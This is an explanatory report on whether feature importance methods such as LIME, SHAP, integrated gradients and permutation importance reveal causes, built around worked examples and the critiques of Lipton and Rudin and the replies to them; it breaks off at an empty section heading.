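# Can feature importance explanations capture causation? The critiques of Lipton, Rudin and Plumb, and the replies

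## What importance scores are, and two things they might explain

Feature importance methods are techniques for explaining the predictions of machine-learning models. A feature is one input variable of a model, such as an applicant's age, a pixel in an image or a word in an email. An importance score, or feature attribution, is a number representing how much a feature contributed to one prediction, or to the model's predictions or accuracy overall. The explanations are usually post-hoc, meaning that someone computes the scores after training the model. People want them because the models that predict best are often black boxes, too complicated for a person to follow. Some models are black boxes because their owners keep them secret.

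In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2020) interviewed roughly fifty people at about thirty organisations. Feature importance was the most common kind of explanation in use, mostly among engineers checking their own models. One firm that serves lenders produces explanations like "55% of the decision was decided by your age". Most people would read that as a claim about causes. It could mean that the age on the form caused the model's refusal, or that being that age causes people to default, and it isn't obvious that the number supports either reading. The computer scientists Zachary Lipton, Cynthia Rudin and Gregory Plumb have each given a different reason for doubt, and defenders of the scores have answered them. Following the dispute requires knowing how the scores are produced and some vocabulary from the study of causation.

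### Four ways to score a feature

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, use a toy lending model whose arithmetic is easy to check. It takes two features, annual salary and bank balance, and approves the loan if the salary plus five times the balance is at least $225,000. An applicant who earns $75,000 and has $25,000 in the bank is refused because the total is only $200,000. A model this simple doesn't need importance scores, but suppose the formula is secret and only the inputs and outputs are visible.

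LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, replaces the black box with a simple model that only has to be right near one input. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or the patches of an image. They make many copies of the input with randomly chosen parts blanked out, and run the black box on every copy. Then they fit a linear model that predicts the black box's output from which parts are present. Copies close to the original get more weight in the fit. The linear model's coefficients are the scores, and only a handful of parts may have a nonzero one. For a patient with a prediction of flu, the result might be a short list in which sneezing and headache count towards the prediction and the absence of fatigue counts against it.

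LIME can reveal that a model relies on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it was right 94% of the time on posts held back from training. LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. LIME handles some cases badly. If a model labels sepia-toned images as "retro", no list of patches will explain it, because the tone covers the whole image. And if the black box is strongly curved even close to the input, a straight line may not fit it.

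Shapley-based scores come from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among players who contribute unequally: let the players join one at a time, note how much the total changes when each one joins, and average over every possible order of joining. In the machine-learning version the players are features and the total is the model's output. The score of feature *i* is

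$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *N* is the set of all *d* features, and *S* runs over every group of features without *i*. The fraction is the share of joining orders in which exactly the members of *S* come before *i*, and the bracket is what *i* adds when it joins them.

The scores then depend on the value function *v*, the rule for what the model outputs when only some of the features are known. A model can't run with inputs missing, so the rule has to fill them in. In SHAP, the best-known version, Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, define *v(S)* as the model's average output given the values of the features in *S*. To make the computation manageable, they often draw the missing values without regard to the known ones. This replaces a conditional expectation with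 a marginal one, which becomes important later in this report.

Suppose the average loan applicant earns 90,000 and has 30,000 in the bank. If we know nothing about our applicant, we expect a total of 240,000. If we put in her salary and leave the balance at its average, the total falls by 15,000. Putting in her actual balance lowers it by another 25,000. Starting with the balance gives the same two numbers, because this model is a plain sum. So the scores are −15,000 for salary and −25,000 for balance, and they add up to the difference between her total and the average total.

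Lundberg and Lee proved that only Shapley values have a certain set of attractive properties. One is that the scores add up to the prediction, as they just did. Another is consistency: if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its score should not fall. LIME's regression also returns Shapley values if the altered copies are weighted in a particular way, but not with the weights that Ribeiro and colleagues chose by rule of thumb. The uniqueness proof takes the value function as given, so it doesn't help in choosing one. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey of these methods, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, say that this choice often matters more than any other in the procedure.

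Neural networks allow a more direct approach, since for them one can compute the gradient: how fast the output changes as each input changes by a tiny amount. A large gradient at some pixel suggests that the pixel matters. The trouble is that outputs can go flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a function that climbs from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At *x* = 2 the gradient is zero, and so is the score, even though the output depends on nothing but *x*. Their remedy is integrated gradients. It starts from a baseline *x′*, an input that stands for the absence of any signal (for a photograph, an all-black image), moves in a straight line to the actual input, and adds up the gradients along the way:

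$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x_i')\int_0^1\frac{\partial f\bigl(x'+\alpha(x-x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second, so the integral is one half. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which equals the change in the output. In general, the scores add up to the difference between the outputs at the input and at the baseline.

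This sounds a lot like the Shapley property, but the two methods can disagree even on very small problems. Take a model that returns the smaller of two inputs, with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). On the straight path between them, the first input is always the smaller one, so integrated gradients attributes the whole output to it. The Shapley calculation changes the inputs one at a time. Whichever input is changed first has no effect, since the other is still 0, and whichever is changed second raises the output by 1, so each gets one half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer to the other is "somewhat subjective". They had also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type to satisfy certain axioms. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others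 have since found counterexamples, and supply four new sets of axioms that do identify it uniquely.

Permutation importance, which Leo Breiman introduced in 2001 for random forests, a type of model, scores a feature for the model as a whole. An analyst measures the model's error on past cases with known outcomes. Then she shuffles one column, so that each borrower gets another borrower's salary, and measures the error again. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, define the score as the error after shuffling divided by the error before. (This is the same Rudin who objects to explaining black boxes.) A score of 2 means the error doubles, and a score of 1 means the model does not rely on the feature. Others report the difference between the two errors instead. In a worked example from SLDS-LMU, a machine-learning teaching group in Munich, shuffling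 the year in a model of bicycle rentals raises the average error by 816. Shuffling can also create unusual borrowers, such as one with a cleaner's salary and a surgeon's savings, and the training data may have included nobody like them.

Of the four, only permutation importance uses real outcomes. LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients need only the model's outputs, so one could compute them even for a model that predicts repayment no better than chance.

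With so many choices involved, the methods unsurprisingly give different answers. In a comparison that Sarpong and Commey cite, Krishna and colleagues ran six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions, and that anyone who publishes scores should publish the assumptions too. That seems right, but it doesn't settle what kind of fact a score would be if everyone agreed on the assumptions.

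### Observing a salary and setting one

The standard vocabulary for causal questions owes most to the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, sorts such questions into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. The lending example can illustrate all of them once we add a fact about the world that Karimi and colleagues build into it, namely that people in this world save 30% of their salary:

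balance := 0.3 × salary + *U*

*U* stands for everything else that affects the balance, such as gifts, rent and bad luck. The sign := shows that the equation has a direction, from salary to balance. A causal graph shows this direction with an arrow from each cause to its direct effect, here from salary to balance. A structural causal model consists of the graph, an equation like this for each variable, and a distribution for the unobserved influences.

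An association is a pattern in observed data. For example, the lender can look up in its records what balances applicants who earn 85,000 tend to have. This is written P(balance | salary = 85,000).

An intervention sets a variable from outside. For example, Pearl writes P(balance | do(salary = 85,000)) for the distribution of balances people would have if their employers raised their salaries to 85,000. The do-operator replaces the variable's equation in the structural causal model with a constant and erases every arrow that points into the variable, leaving all the other equations unchanged. Intervening differs most clearly from observing when we reason from an effect back to its cause. If we observe that somebody has 30,000 in the bank, we should raise our estimate of her salary, because high salaries produce large balances. But if a rich aunt tops up the account to 30,000, that intervention,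 do(balance = 30,000), cuts the arrow from salary to balance, so we learn nothing about the salary.

A counterfactual is about how a particular past case would have turned out if something had been different. For example, would our applicant have got her loan if she had earned 85,000? Her salary accounts for 22,500 of her 25,000 balance, so her *U* must be 2,500. We keep *U* fixed, since it belongs to her, and change only her salary. Her balance becomes 25,500 plus 2,500, or 28,000, and the model's total becomes 85,000 plus five times 28,000, or exactly 225,000, so she would have got the loan. No experiment can check this directly, because nobody can rerun the same applicant's life with a different salary.

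Pearl's main claim about the three levels is that information from a lower level is never enough to answer a question at a higher one. The lender can't learn what a raise would do from records alone, however many it collects. The usual obstacle is a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together. Suppose that family wealth helps people get well-paid jobs and also adds to their bank balances. Then the records might show an extra 5,000 in the bank for every extra 10,000 of salary, although a raise of 10,000 would add only 3,000. If the lender knows how wealthy each family is, it can compare applicants within each level of wealth and then average the results, weighting each level by how common it is. That gives the correct effect provided wealth is the only confounder, but the lender can't confirm this from the records and needs other grounds for assuming it.

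### The model or the world

In the lending example there are two different things for a cause to be a cause of. One is the model's output, approval or refusal. The other is what the lender wanted to predict in the first place, which is whether people repay. Freiesleben (2022), in *What Does Explainable AI Explain?*, a doctoral thesis in the philosophy of science, crosses this distinction with the one between association and cause. He calls the real-world process that a model predicts the phenomenon, and he argues that much of the confusion about explanation methods comes from not saying which of four questions a method is meant to answer. In lending terms they would be:

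| | Association | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| **The model** | Does the model approve high earners more often? | If this applicant's salary were 85,000, would the model approve her? |
| **The phenomenon** | Do high earners repay more often? | Would a raise make this applicant more likely to repay? |

Freiesleben's example is a model that predicts strokes, and he matches each question to somebody who needs the answer. A doctor who disagrees with a prediction wants to know which features went into it, which is a question about associations within the model. An insurer that fears customers will game its model needs to know how the output responds when inputs change. A scientist looking for unknown risk factors wants to know which features are associated with actual strokes. A patient wants to know what to do to avoid a stroke.

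A correct answer to one of these questions can be badly wrong as an answer to another. Freiesleben imagines a patient who takes a drug that lowers her blood pressure, and with it her predicted risk, but raises her actual risk of stroke as a side effect. It was true that lowering her blood pressure would improve the model's prediction, but this was terrible advice for preventing a stroke.

The causal question about the model is also ambiguous, because there are two ways to change an applicant's salary. Somebody could type 85,000 into the form and leave the balance at 25,000, in which case the total is 210,000 and the model still rejects her. Or she could actually get the raise, in which case her savings grow as well and the model approves her. Both are interventions, and both concern the model's output, but they give opposite answers because only the second includes the real-world effect of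 her salary on her savings. Much of the argument over whether importance scores are "causal" arises because people have different changes in mind.

Drawing conclusions about the phenomenon from the model takes a separate argument. Fisher and colleagues point out that many models may predict about equally well while relying on different features, so a high score for salary in one of them might reflect an accident of training. The argument is easier to make for association than for causation. Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022), in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning*, start from the standard statistical result that, when error is squared, the best possible model returns the average outcome among cases with the given feature values. A good enough model therefore approximates a real association, which a suitable method can estimate with error bars. They don't extend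 this to causes in the world, because an ordinary predictive model gives no access to them without further assumptions.

They also warn against confusing the auditor's job with the scientist's. An auditor who distrusts the model may want to test it on absurd inputs, because its behaviour there is still a fact about the model. A scientist who wants to learn about the world from the model should keep to realistic cases. In his thesis, Freiesleben gives the example of a basketball player whose height someone changes from 2.10 metres to 1.50 without changing his weight or skills. The model will return a number, but it is hard to see what anyone could learn about basketball from it.

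Freiesleben acknowledges that there may be other questions besides his four. His questions fit models that predict a known target from a set of features, and they work well for importance scores. They fit less well when the aim is to find out what the parts inside a neural network represent. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), which came after the thesis, still lists the confusions they address, about explanatory levels and causation, as the two conceptual confusions behind the field's problems.

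Lipton doubts that a model trained on associations can reveal causes in the world. Rudin doubts that an explanation added afterwards matches what the model computes. Like Rudin, Plumb writes about the model, but he asks how its output changes when someone changes the input, which is a causal question.

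## Lipton's argument that learned associations need not be causes

*The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) makes the causal argument in only two short paragraphs. Lipton mainly objects that researchers call their models interpretable without saying what they mean. He lists what people hope to get from an interpretation: grounds for trusting the model, knowledge of causes, some assurance that the model will work in new conditions, useful information generally, and fair decisions. Supervised learning, which trains a model on past cases with known outcomes, doesn't aim at any of these, because it adjusts the model only to reduce its errors. Lipton suggests that people ask for an interpretation when they want more than low error.

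### From low error to causes

This kind of training does not favour causes over other patterns. Lipton's revised version of 2018 gives the example of an image classifier trained on pictures in which only basketballs are orange. The classifier may label anything orange a basketball, and it would still do well on similar pictures held back from training.

Researchers nevertheless use such models to learn about the world. Lipton mentions a simple regression that shows a strong association between thalidomide and birth defects, or between smoking and lung cancer. Both associations turned out to be causal, but the regression alone couldn't have established that, because there could always be an unobserved confounder.

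An invented example shows that a feature can have a positive Shapley value even if it has no effect on the outcome. Suppose smoking is harmless, but half the population carries a gene that separately raises the chances of smoking and of getting lung cancer. Of the carriers, 80% smoke and 10% get cancer. Of the non-carriers, 20% smoke and 1% get cancer. Then 8.2% of smokers get cancer, against 2.8% of non-smokers. A model whose only input is whether somebody smokes will predict those two figures. Since the average risk is 5.5%, the Shapley value of smoking for any smoker is +2.7 percentage points.

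Now suppose there is no such gene, and smoking raises the risk from 2.8% to 8.2%. The records of who smokes and who gets cancer are the same as before, so the trained model and the score are too. Yet giving up smoking would now cut the risk by about two thirds, whereas it would make no difference if the gene were responsible. A better explanation method couldn't distinguish the two cases, because the model is identical in both.

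Lipton allows that interpretations could suggest hypotheses for scientists to test by experiment. He cites 2005 work by Liu and colleagues, who favoured certain models because they might give clues about how bodily signals relate to emotional states. Methods for inferring causes from observational data also exist, but they tend to rely on strong assumptions. He concludes only that nothing guarantees a learned association is causal. A score can still point to a real cause under suitable assumptions, but those assumptions have to come from outside the model.

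### The asthma patients

Lipton's best-known example comes from a project of the mid-1990s, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, describe. The aim was to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks were the most accurate models. On one dataset they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a standard linear method. (The score is the chance that a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived.)

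A less accurate system that learned readable rules produced the rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatics straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients.

The team inferred that the neural network had learned the asthma pattern, although people often tell the story as if somebody had caught the network making the mistake. Nobody could see what the network had learned, but the team reasoned that if the rules had picked up the pattern, the network certainly had too. The logistic regression had also picked it up, but the team could correct that model by changing its weight on asthma. The team could have repaired the network as well, for example by retraining it without asthmatics, but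 rejected it because it might contain similar patterns that nobody had noticed, perhaps about pregnant women.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients, and trained a more accurate kind of readable model, which adds up a separate curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. Asthma still lowered the predicted risk. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered it too, and the researchers suspect that these patients also got earlier or more aggressive care.

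Lipton discusses the case under transferability, or whether a model still works when conditions change. If hospitals used this model to decide whom to admit, asthmatics would get less of the care that had kept them alive, and its predictions would no longer be accurate.

Asthma led to intensive care, which led to survival. This isn't confounding, because intensive care is not a common cause of asthma and survival. Under the hospitals' admission habits at the time, having asthma may really have lowered a pneumonia patient's risk of death, in which case the model had found a genuine effect. It was still the wrong effect to act on, because the hospitals needed to know how likely a patient was to die if they sent her home. That is a question about an intervention on her treatment, and the records contained few asthmatics who had gone without intensive care.

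Medical researchers still face the same difficulty. *Artificial Intelligence Models for Mortality and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a systematic review of models for patients with sepsis in intensive care, found that 64 studies reported explanations, most commonly from SHAP, importance rankings or LIME. These explanations often highlighted treatment with vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Since doctors give these drugs to very ill patients, a high importance score may reflect how ill the patients were rather than any harm from the drugs. The review warns that importance does not establish causality.

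### A weight that changes sign

Many people regard linear models as interpretable because each feature has a single weight. Lipton objects that the weights can be fragile. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination might be positive or negative, depending on whether the features also include old age, infancy or a weak immune system. He gives no figures, but it is easy to make some up:

| | Vaccinated | Not vaccinated |
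|---|---|---|
| **Old** | 16% of 800 people catch flu | 20% of 200 |
| **Young** | 1% of 200 | 5% of 800 |
| **Everyone** | 13% of 1,000 | 8% of 1,000 |

A model given only vaccination learns a weight of +5 percentage points for it, but a model also given age learns a weight of −4 points for vaccination. Both weights correctly summarise the same records, and both models are fully transparent.

Adding age helps here because age is a confounder. Old people are more likely both to get vaccinated and to catch flu. But adding features doesn't always help. Suppose the model also included flu antibody levels. Since the vaccine works largely by producing antibodies, the weight on vaccination might shrink to almost nothing, and a careless reader would conclude that the vaccine was useless. To know which features to include, we need a causal graph, which the model doesn't provide. Caruana and colleagues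 similarly warn that their own model's curves are so easy to read that people are tempted to interpret them causally, yet some of the curves would change if someone added or removed features and retrained the model.

The causal problem therefore affects interpretable models as well as black boxes. In *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, Lipton (2017) says that people blame the opacity of neural networks for faults that all supervised learning shares, and that linear models also fail to separate essential from spurious correlations. Replacing black boxes with inherently interpretable models, as Rudin proposes, doesn't solve this problem, though it may be a good idea for other reasons.

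### Misleading explanations of the model

Lipton's separate complaints about post-hoc explanations concern the model more than the world. Explanations can be plausible but misleading, especially when they are designed to satisfy an audience. He describes a system by Krening and colleagues in which one model chooses actions and another, trained to imitate human players' explanations, puts the strategy into words. The second model's output may sound convincing without faithfully describing what the first model does. People also give misleading explanations. Admissions officers have attributed decisions to "leadership" or "originality" when the real reason was race or gender.

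Lipton also criticizes saliency maps, which use gradients to highlight the pixels that would most influence an image classifier's output. Such a map is only local, and moving a single pixel may produce a very different one. In the 2018 version, he criticizes LIME as well. People mostly use it on models whose gradients they could have computed directly, and Lipton finds it unclear what LIME then provides "besides a noisy estimate of the gradient". The result also depends on how the user divides the image into patches, and without a precise objective nobody can say which way is correct. He therefore asks anyone who offers a post-hoc explanation to state its purpose and show that it achieves it.

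Lipton demands evidence, but he doesn't reject post-hoc explanation altogether. He grants that it can be informative without revealing how a model works, as when a diagnostic model helps a doctor by pointing to similar past cases. It also lets people keep using an accurate black-box model. He denies that linear models are always more interpretable than neural networks, since a linear model with a huge number of features can be harder to follow than a compact network. Linear models seem to have the better record in studying nature, but he knows of no theoretical reason why they must. Nothing in his argument rules out that SHAP scores from a neural network could be as good a source of hypotheses as regression weights.

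### What the replies dispute

Those who reply mostly accept that association isn't causation, and ask what the explanation was supposed to explain. Freiesleben and König (2023), in *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, credit Lipton with showing that the field lacks a clear problem to solve, and list eight misconceptions that have persisted since. Two of these are that an explanation method needs no purpose and that a single best method will serve every purpose. For example, telling a refused loan applicant that she is too old doesn't help her if she wants to know what to change, but it could be what she needs to contest the decision.

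Their remedy is to state what needs explaining (such as the model's prediction or the real outcome), what is supposed to explain it, and how the two are linked. They say the link people want is usually causal, which is harder to establish than an association.

Freiesleben and König are less troubled than Lipton by misleading explanations. Other researchers have built models that make LIME and SHAP give almost any desired explanation, and some conclude that the methods are wrong. Freiesleben and König reply that a simple description of a complicated model has to leave things out. They argue that the method correctly describes one aspect of the model, which people mistake for the whole. They recommend using several methods, since somebody could hardly fool all of them at once. This is sensible advice for an auditor with access to the model, but it is not much help to a loan applicant who receives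 one explanation, chosen by the lender.

The philosopher David Watson also distinguishes faithfulness to the model from faithfulness to the system it represents. Freiesleben and colleagues agree with him that methods which keep to realistic combinations of features can be faithful to the real-world phenomenon. Watson thinks such methods reveal causes, but Freiesleben and colleagues reply that without further assumptions they reveal only associations. The smoking example supports this reply. With a single feature there are no unrealistic combinations to avoid, and the score is +2.7 whether the cause is smoking or the gene.

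Karimi (2026), in *Position: Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, takes the causal view furthest. He argues that explanation methods keep disagreeing because researchers neglect the true causal model of whatever they are explaining, which is the only thing that could settle the disagreement. This is a model of the world when the question is about bias in society, and a model of the network when the question is about a network's internal workings. Karimi offers a proof that the true causal model is enough to answer all the main kinds of explanation question. The proof shows less than it seems to, because he defines an accurate answer as the one the true causal model gives. It also assumes that there are no unmeasured confounders, and Lipton worries precisely that there may be some.

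### When the question is only about the model

Lipton's causal argument mostly doesn't apply when an explanation is meant to describe the model rather than the world. If we change the asthma entry in an asthmatic patient's record to "no", leave everything else the same and run the model again, any rise in the predicted risk was caused by that change. A hidden gene or hospital policy can't be responsible, because the model's output depends only on its inputs. In the flu example, changing "not vaccinated" to "vaccinated" raises the predicted risk by 5 points in the model that leaves out age. This is a true causal statement about the model, even though the vaccine itself lowers the risk.

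Lipton's argument also applies to questions about the model itself if the analyst can't run it. Suppose a regulator has only a lender's past decisions, which were made by a secret formula that uses just the applicant's bank balance. High earners tend to have larger balances, so the formula approves them more often, and the regulator might mistake this association for a cause and conclude that the formula takes salary as an input.

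Sarpong and Commey list three kinds of claim that have appeared in published applied papers: that a feature caused a prediction, that raising a feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its score, and that one feature matters more than another for the underlying phenomenon. They say that no standard attribution method supports any of these without strong assumptions about how the data arose. This is Lipton's point about the third claim, and it seems right there, but it seems too broad for the two claims about the prediction. Anyone with access to the model can raise an input by one unit and see how the prediction changes, without knowing where the data came from. The claim about raising a feature by one unit often fails this test. The applicant in the lending example has a salary score of −15,000, but one more dollar of salary on the form raises her total by exactly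 one dollar.

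## Rudin's argument that explanations of black boxes do not show what the model computes

Rudin (2018) doubts that importance scores are right about the model, which is a separate question from whether they reveal causes in the world. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* objects to training a black box and then building a second, simpler model to explain it. Rudin is mainly concerned with decisions that can ruin lives, such as those about bail, parole and medical treatment.

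Rudin first argues that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly would be the same model, and we could use it instead of the black box. So any explanation that differs from the black box must be wrong somewhere. If a simple model agrees with a black box for 90% of defendants, a tenth of the explanations are wrong, and a defendant doesn't know whether hers is one of them. Rudin concludes that we can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

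This objection is less damaging than it sounds, because anyone who can run both models can check whether they agree about a particular defendant and ignore the explanation if they don't. It also applies only to explanations meant to reproduce the model's predictions. The salary score of −15,000 in the lending example doesn't reproduce a prediction, and it is exactly correct as a Shapley value, although it leaves out most of the formula. Rudin has a more serious objection to explanations that get the predictions right.

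### Right predictions from the wrong features

COMPAS is a proprietary formula that American courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate whether somebody will be arrested again. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused it of racial bias. Its journalists couldn't see the formula, so they fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores. Race had an effect in this model even after they allowed for age and criminal history, so they concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.

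Rudin thinks this conclusion was unjustified. Most models that predict re-arrest use age and criminal history but not race. Since both are correlated with race, a second model could imitate the predictions fairly well with a rule like "this person is predicted to be arrested because they are black". COMPAS also seems to be nonlinear, so a linear model that imitates it may misrepresent how it uses age.

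An invented example shows how badly this can go wrong. Suppose a secret risk score depends only on age. It is 10 for 20-year-olds and 4 for anyone aged 30 or over. In the records, the black defendants are all 20 or 40 and the white defendants are all 30. An analyst fits a linear model and gets

score = 13 − 0.3 × age + 3 if the defendant is black

| Defendant | Secret score | Linear explanation |
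|---|---|---|
| Black, aged 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Black, aged 40 | 4 | 4 |
| White, aged 30 | 4 | 4 |
| Black, aged 30 (nobody in the records) | 4 | 7 |

The explanation is right about every defendant in the records, yet it gives 3 points to race, which the secret score never uses. A straight line can't fit a score that drops steeply and then levels off, and adding points for race happens to correct the error.

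The mistake is about what causes the model's score. "The score is higher because he is black" implies that the score would be lower if the record gave his race as white and everything else stayed the same. The explanation predicts a drop of 3 points, but the score wouldn't change, because race isn't an input. The regulator might make the same mistake by concluding from past loans that a secret formula used salary.

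Race might still be a cause in another sense. If police stop black people more often, being black may lead to more arrests, and a model that counts arrests will then give higher scores. The applicant's salary had the same ambiguity, since typing a new number into the form had a different effect from an actual raise. Rudin argues only that the model doesn't use race directly. She doesn't show that COMPAS treats black defendants fairly, or even that it ignores race, which is hard to establish while the formula remains secret.

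The example counts mostly against explanations that people fit to past decisions. LIME, SHAP and permutation importance instead run the black box on altered inputs. An analyst who could run COMPAS could change the race entry, if there was one, and see whether the score changed. But even when analysts can run the model, a Shapley value based on conditional expectations can be nonzero for a feature the model ignores, because that feature helps predict the others.

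### The husky and the flute

An explanation can also be accurate but give too little information. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a Siberian husky, one highlighting the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute". The two maps look essentially the same. They show which part of the picture affected the output but not how the network used it, so they can't explain why it would assign one label rather than the other.

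One photograph can't show how common this is, but Rudin expects it to happen often because saliency maps tend to highlight edges whatever the label. Researchers usually publish only the map for the correct label, which hides the problem. If the maps for all labels look alike, the published one will look sensible even when the network is always wrong.

Rudin proposes calling such outputs "summaries of predictions", "summary statistics" or "trends" instead of explanations, since many of them show how predictions vary with the features. In Freiesleben's terms, she accepts them as descriptions of association within the model but not of cause. These names would suit ProPublica's linear model well. They would work less well for the result of changing one input and rerunning the model, because that is an experiment rather than a summary.

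### Three rules in place of COMPAS

Rudin prefers models that need no separate explanation. An inherently interpretable model has a restricted form, so that people can use it directly or so that it respects something they know about the subject. For example, the designer may require that predicted risk never falls as the number of past offences rises, or that the model is a sum of separate effects. She also lists causality as a possible constraint but doesn't develop the idea.

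Her best-known example is a replacement for COMPAS. It predicts an arrest within two years if the person is

- a man aged 18 to 20,
- aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or
- anyone with more than three prior offences.

Otherwise it predicts no arrest. It looks like something a person made up, but it came from an algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the list of rules *f* that minimises

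$$\frac{\text{number of training cases that } f \text{ gets wrong}}{\text{number of training cases}}+\lambda\times(\text{number of rules in } f)$$

The constant λ is the penalty for each rule. If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if doing so cuts the error by at least one percentage point. The search is hard in general, but CORELS found the best list for this dataset in under a minute.

On data from Broward County in Florida, the three rules and COMPAS had similar rates of false alarms and missed arrests. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information per person. If clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also leaves out how serious the current crime is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many don't know they need to. Judges would easily notice the same omission in three printed rules.

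This comparison is a strong case against COMPAS, but weaker evidence about black boxes in general. Rudin points out that COMPAS did not come from machine learning. Experts designed it, and it would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. The comparison therefore doesn't show that three rules can match a deep neural network.

Rudin has other evidence that interpretable models can be as accurate as black boxes. In a 2018 competition on predicting credit defaults, the interpretable models did as well as the black boxes. When she helped to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Interpretable results let the team correct the data, which helped much more than changing the algorithm. Both projects used tables of meaningful features, where she says differences between algorithms are usually small. For images, she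 describes a network that recognises birds by comparing parts of a photograph, such as the head or the throat, with stored examples. It was about as accurate as the ordinary networks it was based on.

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect accurate interpretable models. If many models can predict about equally well, as Fisher and colleagues pointed out, a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one. She presents this as a hypothesis. It doesn't guarantee that such a model exists for any particular problem, and finding one may take a lot of computing and expert time.

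### Exact weights and uncertain causes

Another of Rudin's models, a five-item scoring system for re-arrest within three years, shows the limits of interpretability. Two or more prior arrests add a point, and so does any prior arrest for breaking a local ordinance. Being 40 or older at release subtracts a point. A total of 1 means a risk of 50.0%, and a total of 2 means 73.1%.

A 30-year-old with three prior arrests, one of them under a local ordinance, has a score of 2. If a court struck the ordinance arrest from his record, his score would fall to 1 and his predicted risk would drop by 23.1 percentage points. We can work this out from the printed table without any explanation method, and it is certain to be right about the model. But we have no reason to think that erasing the record would make him less likely to be arrested.

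Rudin agrees with Lipton that in purely predictive models, such as those for re-arrest, the importance of a variable does not reflect a causal relationship with the outcome. She has also helped to prove a link between permutation importance and treatment effects, but it depends on assumptions about how the data arose. A causal constraint might help, but someone would have to know the causes first.

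A readable model does offer a better chance of noticing something suspicious. Rudin mentions a neural network for reading X-rays that relied on the word "portable" in the image, which indicated the type of machine and not the patient's condition. She says this could never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model "or even an explainable model". The last phrase is a significant concession, because it means an imperfect explanation can reveal a serious fault.

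### When a false explanation is good enough

The philosopher Emily Sullivan builds a reply to Rudin on this kind of usefulness. In *SIDEs* (2024), she argues that falsehood alone can't be the problem, because scientists routinely use idealisations, or deliberate distortions. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that gas particles don't interact, but at low pressure and high temperature the interactions hardly affect how pressure, volume and temperature are related. Physicists can check this by adding increasingly detailed corrections, which turn out to be tiny. At high pressure the law fails and they use a different one.

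Other distortions do harm. In 2021 a model of nitrogen pollution used by the Dutch health institute RIVM assumed, to save computation, that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This assumption put too much of the blame on farms, and the institute later removed it. Sullivan adopts a theory of idealisation on which a distortion is acceptable if it changes only things that make no difference to the result.

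She suggests ways to test whether an explanation meets this standard. One is to check that the explanation and the black box give the same output for every input. Another is to remove the features the explanation treats as irrelevant and see whether the black box still makes the same decision. The second test matters because, as Rudin objects, an explanation can use the wrong features. An explanation that attributed every re-arrest prediction to race might match all the black box's predictions, but the black box could not make them without age and criminal history, the only features it uses.

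Sullivan doesn't think today's methods pass. In a comparison by Lakkaraju and colleagues, the best method agreed with the black box about 85% of the time, and LIME often did worse. Sullivan knows of no experiment that carries out the removal test, and she doubts that LIME and SHAP would pass it reliably, because both can miss the most important feature in models that researchers built to fool them. Her reply therefore defends the idea of a good, simplified explanation more than the methods people use.

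Using the removal test also means accepting much of Rudin's argument, because the test requires more than matching predictions. It depends on what the black box would do if someone removed information, which is a causal question about the model.

Sullivan acknowledges that physicists know where the gas law breaks down, whereas loan applicants don't know where LIME does. Like Freiesleben and König, she suggests using several methods together, as chemists do with two incompatible models of chemical bonds. But she warns that conflicting explanations may confuse people who aren't engineers.

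### A language model with labelled concepts

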